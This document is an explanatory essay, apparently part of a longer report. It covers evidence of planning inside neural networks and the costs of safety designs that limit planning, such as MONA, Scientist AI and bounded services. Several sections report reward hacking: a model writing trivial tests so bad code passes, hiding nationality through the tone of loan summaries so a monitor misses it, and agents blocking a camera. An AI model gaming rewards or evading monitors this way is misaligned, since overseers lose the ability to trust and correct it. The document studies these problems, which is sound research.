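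An accurate world model doesn't prove that a system plans, and a system can also plan with a poor one. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) trained versions of MuZero with an extra network that turns its imagined states back into pictures. In three Atari games, the pictures showed small moving objects less reliably as MuZero imagined further ahead. They became much worse beyond five steps, the furthest that MuZero predicts in training. MuZero still played well because its search made up for many of the errors, although very large searches could make it play worse.

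The theorem also requires competence at many different goals. It doesn't apply to Leela's network, whose only goal is to win at chess, or to an Atari system whose only goal is to score points in one game. The proof needs far fewer goals than the theorem's statement suggests, but they are strange ones, such as betting on how often a door will open, and a good household robot might be bad at them.

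An experiment suggests that the theorem's competence requirement is stricter than necessary. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that an accurate model could be recovered from any of them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging for applying the theorem to imperfect agents, though 20 states is a tiny environment.

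### Planning in Sokoban

Researchers have to study a system itself to find out whether it plans. They have done this most thoroughly with systems that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. A single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network called DRC by ordinary model-free learning. DRC has a memory with the same layout as the board, and it updates this memory several times before each move. Nothing else in its design resembles a planning algorithm. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of levels not used in training. I2A, a rival designed to simulate futures, solved 84% in the same tests, though its designers had earlier reported 90%.

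Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to handle new situations, learn from limited data and perform better when given more time before acting, and DRC did all three. It had trained on levels with four boxes, and its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start, so that it could only update its memory, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network, without the board-shaped memory, did not improve with the delay.

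*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found a similar gain of 4.7% from six thinking steps, with a slight decline beyond 16. The six steps prevented the network from pushing its first box onto a target too early, which it sometimes did without them.

A large set of learned tricks might also work better after a few more rounds of updating, so Bush and colleagues looked inside a DRC network. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the network's internal numbers. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Both did far better than probes trained only on the board itself.

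The predictions for all the squares formed a map of what the network was about to do. The maps usually showed connected routes from boxes to targets. During the first few steps of a level, several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some examples, the network drew a short route that wouldn't work and then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues gave the network five thinking steps, the maps became steadily better predictions of what it later did.

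They then tried to change the plans. They built levels with a short and a long route to the boxes, or a short and a long route for pushing one box to its target. The network normally takes the short route. Using the directions that the probes had learned, they altered its memory to mark the short route as "never" and to point towards the start of the long one. They counted a trial as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random changes of about the same size. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each type.

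| Altered layer | Agent walks the long way | Same, with random changes | Box goes the long way | Same, with random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network therefore uses these internal maps when it acts. Over the first 50 million steps of training, versions of the network with clearer maps gained more from five extra steps of thinking time.

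The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which a better route replaced a bad one. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan switched to the long route along with the network's behaviour, as one would expect if the network had planned again. This is some evidence against the objection that the "never" marks, which they renewed at every step, simply acted as an invisible wall. They also found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small maze game, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in a less tidy environment.

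DRC suggests that planning doesn't need to be programmed in. Someone who classed it as a non-planning system would wrongly conclude that giving up planning carries no efficiency tax in Sokoban, or even helps. Explicit search still solved more of the hardest levels. A tree search guided by a small DRC network solved 94% in ten hours, while a larger DRC network solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

### Look-ahead in Leela's chess network

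Leela's policy network plays strong chess without search. It might do this by recognising patterns or by working out what happens next. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this on 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't. Each solution includes at least the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up.

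The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues made a copy of each position with a small change, such as an extra pawn, that spoils the solution. They ran the network on the original position but replaced one square's numbers in one layer with those from the altered copy. If the network then gave the right move a lower probability, that square must have held information it needed.

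The square where the follow-up move would land had an unusually large effect on the choice of first move. Replacing that square's numbers in a middle layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues also recorded the largest effect in each puzzle from any square other than the altered one and the landing squares of the player's two moves. That effect averaged only 0.55, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

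They also found a connection, a single number among about 1.5 million of its kind, that carries information from the follow-up move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting it to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, which would lower a 50% probability to 18% or less. A probe could read the follow-up move's landing square from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

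This is good evidence that the network represents its own future moves and uses them to choose the present one, but Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it also compares several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on 609 puzzles where the network rated two first moves about equally good. Disrupting the landing square of one option's follow-up move often made the network more likely to choose the other option. Cruz also found traces of the player's moves up to the seventh move of a solution, counting both sides, although the traces of the seventh were faint.

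These results leave some doubt about whether the network plans. The landing squares of the opponent's replies had little direct effect in either study, which is odd if the network is playing out the game internally. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may have been too obvious to matter. A network that had seen many similar combinations might also recall where the player's second move usually lands without simulating the moves before it, and Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The puzzles are also unusually tactical, so they don't show how often the network looks ahead in an ordinary game.

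Look-ahead also doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes 8,648 puzzles that the network solves in a middle layer and then gets wrong in its final answer. The look-ahead works much as usual in these positions, but the last layers favour safer moves, and most of the solutions involve a sacrifice. When the researchers altered a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. Finding look-ahead inside a network therefore doesn't show how much the network's performance depends on it. Someone who saw only the wrong moves might also mistakenly conclude that the network couldn't look ahead.

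Leela's network is a weaker example than DRC of planning in a system that was not built to plan, because Leela's network was trained to match the results of search, while DRC had no planner to copy.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. In the best-known example, the first line ends with "grab it" and the model ends the second with "rabbit". Anthropic, which makes the model, says its researchers had expected Haiku to write word by word without much forethought.

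TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that the model was already considering words that rhyme with "grab it" at the break between the two lines. Lindsey and colleagues tested whether these words affected the line it wrote next. When they suppressed the model's internal representation of "rabbit", it wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led naturally to that word but didn't rhyme.

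In a forum discussion, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, one of the researchers explained why next-word training might encourage planning. The right answer to "What do you call someone who studies the stars?" is "An astronomer". The choice of "An" over "A" depends on the next word starting with a vowel, so looking one word ahead makes a model's prediction of the current word more accurate.

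In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used this idea to test open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word made the model write that word and also shaped the words before it. The larger models did better. In the models that passed, a representation of a word such as "accountant" caused the model to write "an" first. With rhymes, the models often identified a suitable word early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

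Other studies disagree about how large a model has to be to plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes to look for information about the rhyme. The largest Qwen3 model and the largest Llama-3 model were the only ones in which this information was clearly more readable at the line break than at later words. But *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models, starting at 1 billion parameters. The disagreement may come partly from how the studies measured planning, because a probe can miss information that a model uses or find information that the model ignores.

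Choosing a rhyme first is a modest kind of planning. The model picks an end point and writes towards it, but nobody has shown that it compares several possible lines by how well they would turn out. A sceptic could call this a habit that a model needs in order to predict rhyming text well. The planning also spans only a handful of words, which is consistent with models' difficulty in tracing long paths without writing out the steps.

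The trend with size may matter more than the rhymes. If larger models look further ahead after the same kind of training, a developer can't rule out planning in a large model by testing a small version of the same design.

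## What do designs that restrict planning on purpose cost?

Nobody has yet measured the total efficiency lost by restricting planning for safety. The best-tested proposal, a training method called MONA, lost little or nothing on the intended task in small experiments, but an overseer could judge those tasks one step at a time. Proposals to build a pure predictor, or to divide work among many limited services, include hardly any performance figures. A policy copied from a planner and then frozen takes little compute to run, but it can't adjust when conditions change. In all four designs, a person or another system still does much of the long-range thinking, and a full measure of efficiency has to include that work.

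### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Some hacks work only when several steps are combined. For example, a coding system might write weak tests and then bad code that passes them. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it also rewards the first step for the success of the second.

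MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) stops passing rewards back. After each step, an overseer scores how useful the action looks for the rest of the task, without watching how it turns out. Training then maximises

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward for action a in state s. Nothing that happens later counts, so the learner is myopic in the sense of γ = 0. It can still act with the future in mind, because the overseer's scores look ahead. MONA doesn't forbid a world model, or planning within a step, and in the coding experiment one step was a response of up to 4,096 tokens.

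In the small maze, a robot trained on the overseer's approval can earn more than one that copies her. Suppose she always turns right, which earns 3, and scores each turn by what she would collect if she took over afterwards. At the entrance, she scores left as 4, because she would then turn right at the next fork and collect 4, and she scores right as 3. A robot trained on these scores goes left and collects 4, while a robot that copied her would collect 3. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that if the approval accurately reflects what an expert would go on to earn, MONA's policy does at least as well as the expert from every state, and is optimal if the expert is.

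But the robot can improve on the expert by only one step. If the overseer would turn the wrong way at the left-hand fork, she scores that branch 0, and the robot never heads for the 4. An ordinary learner would eventually find the 4 by trial and error. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37" in AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move turned out to be brilliant, but a human overseer would probably have given it a low score, because it looked like a blunder to top players.

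The scores don't have to be accurate, as long as the right action scores highest. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves a similar condition for step-by-step rewards in general. If an action that is worse for the final outcome scores highest, or ties for highest, the system can learn to choose it. This can happen when a score is based only on the latest event, because it leaves out earlier evidence.

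### What the tests of MONA found

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments, two of which used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In those two, they gave MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed rewards back to earlier steps.

In the first experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a solution. The researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the model trained the ordinary way had learned to exploit this. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and its solution returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method,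 MONA earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. By design, the applicant's nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible average without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and MONA roughly reached it. The ordinary learner scored higher by describing the same finances more negatively for some nationalities, which the monitor almost never detected.

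MONA's efficiency tax here was up to 0.6 points if we count only the reward. But the researchers wanted decisions that ignored nationality, and by that standard MONA lost almost nothing. The efficiency tax of a safety method can therefore change sign depending on whether we measure the training reward or the result people wanted.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent that blocks the camera with one box can push both boxes in and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the rates from the original researchers' released data:

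| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The approval scores in this test came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly. The result is good evidence that MONA removes the incentive to hack, but it doesn't show how much an imperfect overseer would reduce performance. To explore this, Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the scores. With more noise, the agent had to optimise over several steps to do well, and with a long enough horizon it began blocking the camera again. Even at high noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking, but a developer would have to find it without knowing in advance how many steps a hack takes.

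Heath replaced the perfect scores with more realistic ones from simple models trained on examples. In the best of these runs the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, down from 99.9% with perfect scores. The drop is weak evidence of how much learned approval reduces performance, because Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. The absence of hacking is also weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely finishes the task has few chances to hack. Heath's other figures reuse the original data, so they aren't an independent replication.

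A million training steps also need a million approval scores. A computer can calculate them for a grid, but people can't supply that many for office work or research, so developers would probably have to train a model to predict the overseers' scores. Supplying these scores is MONA's main data burden, and no one has measured it on a realistic task. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. It compared training methods for agents that look up information, and the simplest method, rewarding the final answer, had the highest average accuracy in three of five settings. The study didn't test MONA, but it suggests that developers with a reliable way to check answers may see little reason to collect judgements of each step.

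Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because they expected that people could detect and patch most reward hacking for the time being. Hacking has since proved common when agents have the opportunity. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and judged that seven leading agents hacked in 57.1% of runs. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. MONA would help only with hacks that need several coordinated steps, not with single-step hacks such as code that lists the expected answers to the tests. The 57.1% figure therefore doesn't show how many hacks MONA would have prevented.

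### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a more radical design, the Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would have no goals. Bengio launched a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

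The Scientist AI is allowed to predict the consequences of actions, and it needs a good model of the world to do so. The design restricts its authority to act and its training, which gives it no reward for the effects of its answers. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, say this rules out ordinary reinforcement learning and training objectives based on planning.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design's three stages in detail. First, software rewrites the training text to separate facts from claims. For example, a statement on a web page that the Earth is flat becomes a record that a certain person wrote those words on a certain date. Second, a network learns to estimate the probability of any statement, given this data. It can answer at once or sample several possible explanations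 and average over them. Third, ordinary code decides whether to release the answer.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the last stage with a user who asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance. The code then queries the predictor for the probability of any listed harm if the user sees that number and if the user gets no answer. Releasing the number carries a 30% chance of harm, so the system declines to answer.

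A guarded answer takes three estimates instead of one. If the system averaged each estimate over 20 sampled explanations, it would need at least 60 evaluations, plus the computation to generate the explanations. These numbers are illustrative, since LawZero doesn't seem to have published running costs. Refusals also make the system less useful, because a cautious threshold will block some harmless questions.

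The design also gives up data that it could get from experiments. A reinforcement learner can try something to see what happens, but Fornasiere and colleagues say that the Scientist AI would not run experiments or aim to. If two theories fit the existing data equally well, it averages over them. Someone else has to design and run an experiment to distinguish them, although the Scientist AI could help by forecasting what each theory implies.

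Most of what LawZero has published about the design is argument. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, under certain assumptions about how training works and how rare such predictors are. They argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that nothing in training rewards that coordination. The proof doesn't cover ordinary errors or misuse. They also state what rewriting the data must achieve, but don't give an algorithm for it.

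Another difficulty is that a prediction can affect whether it comes true. A forecast that a bank will fail might cause a run on the bank, so a predictor rewarded for accuracy after the event could learn to make forecasts that come true because they are published. Fornasiere and colleagues propose training the predictor only on questions of the form "if you answered q, how likely would the event be?", for many values of q. They call getting accurate answers to such questions an open problem.

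Scientist AI's developers described it in March 2026 as work in progress. LawZero has also published an experiment on whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity, but it doesn't test how well a Scientist AI performs. How well such a system could perform at best is therefore unknown.

### Many services in place of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) questions the assumption that very capable AI must resemble a single mind pursuing a goal. It proposes comprehensive AI services, a collection of systems that each perform a task. Sotala (2020) defines a service as a system that delivers "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". A superhuman translator would count, and so would a reinforcement learning agent that works in separate episodes. This design limits the scope of each system's task and authority,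 but not how much the system plans within that scope.

Dividing the work gives worse results when the tasks affect each other. Suppose one service books flights and another books hotels. The first finds a flight for £100 that lands at midnight and another for £160 that lands the next morning. It takes the cheaper one, and the second service then has to pay £150 for an extra night. Each service does its own job perfectly, but the trip costs £250 when it could have cost £160.

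A coordinator could avoid this by asking for the prices of both flights and any extra nights, then comparing the totals. That takes more messages and computation, and it means the coordinator is planning. Comparing two flights is trivial, but ten linked decisions with four options each have about a million combinations. The services could reduce the work by exchanging estimates like those a value function provides, or a person could settle the main decisions first. No experiment seems to have measured how much performance a large economy of services would lose compared with a single agent of equal ability. For tasks that barely interact, such as translating a thousand unrelated documents, the loss could be close to zero.

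### A frozen copy of a planner

A developer can also distil a planner into a reactive policy, then freeze the policy and release it without the planner. If conditions stay the same, the loss in performance can be moderate, as with the chess networks that play several hundred rating points below the planners they were distilled from.

Freezing causes a separate loss when conditions change. When the best box in the small maze dropped from 4 to 1, the robot with the table lost 2 points on each of twelve runs before it switched to the box worth 3. A frozen copy would never switch, so after 1,000 runs it would have lost 2,000 points, compared with 24 for the robot with the table.

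Some changes are harmless because they appear in the policy's input. If the robot could read the values of the boxes at the entrance, and had trained on many different values, a frozen policy could choose correctly after the drop. Chess networks cope with new positions for the same reason. Problems arise when a change doesn't appear in the input or when training never covered it. Language agents have a similar weakness. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) notes that agents trained to copy expert behaviour, from people or from stronger models, remain brittle in unfamiliar situations.

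The remedy is to correct the planner's model, plan again and train a new copy. If conditions change every month, the developer pays for this twelve times a year and has to keep the planner working. Until each new copy is ready, the developer either runs the old policy at a loss or stops using it.

In return, people can test a fixed policy at length before release, and it won't learn a new strategy afterwards. They still have to check what it learned from the planner. If the planner had learned to block the camera, the policy would copy that and block the camera without any search. A large fixed network might also plan internally, as the Sokoban network does.

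### Who does the planning instead

The four designs put their costs in different places:

| Design | Data cost | Computation cost | Ceiling | Who does the long-range thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONA | A judgement of every training step | Mostly the overseer's work in training | What the overseer can recognise as useful | The overseer |
| Scientist AI | Rewritten training data, and no experiments of its own | Three or more estimates per guarded answer | Unknown | The people or the code that use its predictions |
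| Bounded services | Training data for each task | Messages and comparisons between services | Depends on how well someone coordinates linked tasks | A coordinator, or the people who divide up the work |
| Frozen copy | The planner's data, and more after each change | High in training, low in use | About the planner's level until conditions change | The planner, before release |

A reader of the last column could object that these designs only move the planning somewhere else. As far as total resources are concerned, this is largely right. If a team of experts spends an hour judging each step, a comparison that counts only the trained system's computation will greatly understate the resources MONA needs. A comparison that leaves out the planner will do the same for a frozen policy.

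Farquhar and colleagues would accept that MONA moves the planning, since that is its purpose. They reply that the source of the foresight matters. Training that optimises later rewards can find strategies that nobody understands, whereas training on an overseer's approval gives the system no incentive to adopt a strategy unless the overseer can see why it would help. This removes an incentive to plan but can't guarantee that the system won't, as the theorem on myopic agents also suggests.

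One of their experiments supports this reply. In the loan task, the foresight had come from a language model overseer that rated each summary, and this prevented the hack. The researchers then replaced the ratings with a simulated outcome, the decision a separate, frozen model made when given the summary. The learner still got no reward for its own later actions, but the hack returned. It learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, which swayed the frozen model.

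The reply gets weaker as the overseer gets more help. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who consults a prediction market, where traders bet on how well each action will turn out. The traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without saying why. The overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it. An overseer strong enough to recognise the next Move 37 may bring back the problem that MONA was meant to solve, so improving performance here can reduce safety.

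LawZero replies that any agency the system needs should sit in code that people can read and audit. The predictor checks the actions that code proposes. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to a proof system, in which an untrusted prover can suggest anything because a reliable verifier checks it. Putting agency in code has an advantage over leaving goals hidden in a network, provided the code stays simple enough to audit. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't stop someone from building the predictor into an agent.

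Drexler's division into services allows agents as one kind of service, so its safety depends on keeping their tasks bounded. Training can undermine such a division. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) trains one model to advise a second, frozen model, and rewards the adviser when the second model does well. The paper warns that on short tasks, the best adviser may solve the problem itself and tell the other model to copy the answer. Similarly, a developer who rewarded the services for their joint result could end up with one that plans for all the others, even though each was still assigned a separate job.

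## Does the cost push developers towards goal-directed systems?

Developers face commercial pressure to build goal-directed systems, but only part of it comes from the performance systems lose without planning. Buyers also want systems that finish a job without waiting for a person, and training on outcomes has made models much better at this. The pressure from a performance gap depends on how readily buyers switch to a better product and on who pays when a system does harm.

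### Tools and agents

The idea of tool AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, he agreed with the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, that very capable agents would be dangerous, but thought nobody needed to build them. His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent can both calculate which action would best meet a target, but the agent carries out the action instead of displaying the calculation.

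The independent researcher Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tool AIs will lose to agent AIs, partly for economic reasons. People who ask for directions want to reach their destination, and people who ask for investment advice want to make money, so a system that delivers the result is worth more to them than one that explains how to get it.

Gwern thinks agents will also be more intelligent, because they can choose their own data and decide how much computation to spend on each problem. Suppose a learner has to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. It needs on the order of 1,000 tests if the temperatures are chosen at random. If it picks them itself, it can halve the range with each test, trying 500, then 250 or 750, and finish in ten. Gwern cites similar theoretical results, in which choosing the examples reduces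 the number needed to reach an error of ε from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε).

A learner can get some data only by acting. A robot arm moving at random almost never grips anything, so a system that only studies recordings of those movements has almost no successes to learn from. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, but it had to play against itself to become superhuman.

This part of the argument uses a very broad idea of an agent. Gwern counts a network that chooses which parts of an image to examine, or how long to keep computing, as taking actions. The melting-point learner would count too, though it only halves an interval repeatedly and has no goals outside the test. A developer could use such methods throughout training and still release a tool. Gwern also acknowledges that the extra flexibility makes systems harder to build, can raise the cost of training, and may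 help or hurt sample efficiency. The claimed advantage is in their final performance.

### The superset proof

Gwern gives a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, which makes it a tool. The set of possible agents therefore includes every tool, and the best member of a set is at least as good as the best member of any subset.

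The proof doesn't show how much better the agent is, and the agent and the tool could perform equally well. Gwern also states two conditions for the proof. The agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and the task has to go on long enough for the agent to make up what it loses by exploring. Suppose a tool earns £10 per task. An agent could earn £11, but finding out which actions help costs it £500. After 200 tasks the agent is £300 behind, and it breaks even after 500.

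Choosing from a larger set of policies also takes more data. Under the guarantee that Foster and colleagues proved for behaviour cloning, going from a million candidate policies to a trillion raises the number of demonstrations needed by about 70%.

One could make the same argument for planning, since a planner can ignore its search and follow its policy. But adding search to the robot controller MR.Q lowered its score on all twelve tasks where Chang and colleagues tried it. A system gains little from being able to ignore bad search results if it can't recognise them. So the proof describes an ideal learner and doesn't guarantee that a particular agent, trained on a particular budget, will beat a well-made tool.

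### When a person is the slowest step

The economic argument is most convincing where people slow the system down. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the limit. If a person accounts for a share h of the time each decision takes, and the software's part becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Gwern's example is a high-frequency trading system in which human oversight causes half the delay (h = 0.5). If the software becomes ten times faster, the whole system makes decisions only 1.8 times faster, and even a thousandfold improvement in the software makes it just under two times faster.

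Removing the person becomes more attractive as the software improves. When the person and the software each take half the time for a decision, removing the person makes decisions twice as fast. Once the software is ten times faster, its part takes 5% of the original time while the person's still takes 50%, so removing the person makes decisions eleven times faster. A trading firm might then accept an unsupervised system that is worse in other ways. The risk is that people can't step in quickly when something goes wrong, which Gwern thinks helps explain the heavy trading losses at Knight Capital.

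The limit concerns delay, though, and much work isn't urgent. A company with ten reports can have ten people check them at once, so oversight costs wages but adds hardly any time. It can also send only some decisions to a person. If one trade in ten needs approval in the example above, the average time falls to a tenth of the original, a speed-up of 10 times instead of 1.8.

People may also stop contributing much when they work with AI systems. In "advanced chess", where human players consult chess programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves. Gwern writes that by about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided the games.

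All this pushes developers towards autonomy, which is different from planning. A developer could in principle give a buyer who wants speed a system that never searches, and it may well be faster than one that does.

### The intelligence forklift

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, accepts that people will build agents but disputes that the agents must supply their own intelligence. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), on the blog Windows on Theory, he compares a language model to a forklift. A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, though the forklift has no plans. In the same way, a person or a small goal-directed program could use the intelligence of a model that only predicts text.

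Barak answered Gwern in a second post on Windows on Theory (2023). He agrees that agents are more useful but argues that usefulness differs from intelligence. At the time, pretraining took a trillion or more gradient steps (adjustments to the network), and the fine-tuning that turned the result into a chatbot took fewer than a million. He therefore estimates that pretraining accounted for more than 99.9% of the computation. Learning from actions and rewards on that scale would have been impractical, because the system would have had to act and wait for a result at each step, whereas the text it learns to predict in pretraining already exists.

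If Barak is right, the part of a system that needs aligning could be small and separate from the part that makes it intelligent. A malicious agent would also have no automatic advantage in intelligence, since everyone else could use the same pretrained model. He is less certain about models that generate their own training data, as chess programs do through self-play. He sees no reason why such a model must acquire goals, but he acknowledges that feedback between its outputs and inputs might change this.

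### What happened to the 99.9%

The estimate was about right for its time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.788 million hours of graphics-chip time, of which only 5,000, or 0.18%, went to post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This share probably understates the role of reinforcement learning, because the developers also distilled reasoning ability from their R1 models, whose training is not included in these figures.

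In June 2025, the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small next to pretraining. That spending has since grown fast. Digital Applied, a vendor's blog, reports that Cursor, which makes programming software, used more computation to post-train its model Composer 1.5 than was used to pretrain the base model. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Scale AI, which supplies DeepMind, Meta and Apple, now works mostly on reinforcement learning. In a November talk, Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, compared the resources needed for leading post-training with those needed for pretraining at the start of 2023.

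The change shows up in ability as well as spending. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models that were about equally good at predicting unseen text. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, so post-training drove the company's progress for 18 months.

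Barak measured intelligence by the amount of computation used in training. By that measure, more than half of the intelligence of a model like Composer 1.5 would come from post-training. But computation may be a poor guide, because reinforcement learning yields little information for the computation it uses. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that late in pretraining, each token still gives a model about 3 bits of information, so 10,000 tokens provide about 30,000 bits. In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, the model may write 10,000 tokens and then receive at most one bit. These bits are not equally valuable, however, since one may record whether a repair worked and another the wording of a careless comment.

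The best recent evidence for Barak comes from Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*. They gave pretrained models a simple prompt and a forgiving interface for calling software tools, then compared them with post-trained versions on multi-step tasks. As Yue and colleagues had found in mathematics, the post-trained models did better on the first attempt, but the pretrained ones usually solved more tasks when given up to 128 attempts. In a simulated online shop, one pretrained model with 31 billion parameters solved about 88% of tasks at least once, against 56% for its post-trained version. But the pretrained model solved no task on every attempt, while the post-trained version did so on 26% of tasks.

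So pretraining had already supplied much of the ability to act, at least in open models of 3 to 35 billion parameters with their reasoning mode off. This may not hold for larger models on harder tasks. Epoch AI argues that reinforcement learning has also enabled models to do some tasks that they previously couldn't do with any amount of extra computation at the time of use. Better prediction still helps, too. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lower pretraining loss led to better results from later reinforcement learning.

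A buyer who wants a repair finished tonight needs the first attempt to succeed, and outcome training helps most with first attempts. This explains why developers use such an inefficient method. But if reinforcement learning uses as much computation as pretraining and adjusts the same network, developers have less reason to hope that the goal-directed part will stay small, and they can no longer treat it as a minor addition to align separately.

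### A growth model of tools and agents

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, tried to estimate what is at stake for the whole economy. It compares a Tool World, where AI only assists people, with an Agent World, where AI can replace workers and create more agents. In Tool World, output is

Y = K^α (A × H)^(1−α)

where K is capital, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers, and α is 0.35. In Agent World, N agents join the workforce, each doing the work of ω people:

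Y = K^α (A × (H + ωN))^(1−α)

If there were as many agents as human workers and each did one person's work, output would immediately rise by about 57%. The number of agents depends on investment in computing hardware, whose price falls 15% each year until it reaches a floor. AI also speeds up research. In Tool World it raises each human researcher's output by 10% to 90%, while in Agent World each AI researcher counts as 1 to 20 human researchers.

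Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations from 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges.

| Scenario | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean GDP in 2045, relative to Tool World |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.97 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.00 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.55 |

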